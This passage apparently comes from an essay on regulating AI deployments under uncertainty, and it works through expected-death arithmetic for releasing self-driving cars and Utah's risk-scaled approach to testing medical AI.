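It could be better to release self-driving cars without waiting for proof that they are safer than human drivers, if they are likely enough to be. Suppose a fleet would drive 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human driving would lead to about 2.2 deaths. Each year of delay would lead to 1.1 extra deaths if the cars are half as deadly as human drivers, while each year of use would lead to 2.2 extra deaths if they are twice as deadly. Releasing them therefore saves lives on average if the chance that they are the safer kind is above two thirds. A regulator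 who is 90% sure that they are, but insists on 95%, would miss the chance to save about 0.8 lives a year on average.

The regulator still has to justify the 90%, and the people the cars kill would not be the same people they save. Unlike Nolla's patients, who choose to use its app, pedestrians don't choose to take part in a test of self-driving cars. The regulator also wouldn't find out quickly about a mistake. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about four deaths in the first year, but a fleet exactly as deadly as them would have an 18% chance of causing at least that many.

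Utah's office is less willing to test a use of AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. This rule is sensible and fits the statistics. Doctors can usually stop an unsuitable acne cream, and 600 patients are enough to reveal a common problem with it. If an AI's mistakes killed one patient in 10,000, there would be a 94% chance of no deaths among the first 600, and evidence of the danger would then have to come from deaths among later patients.
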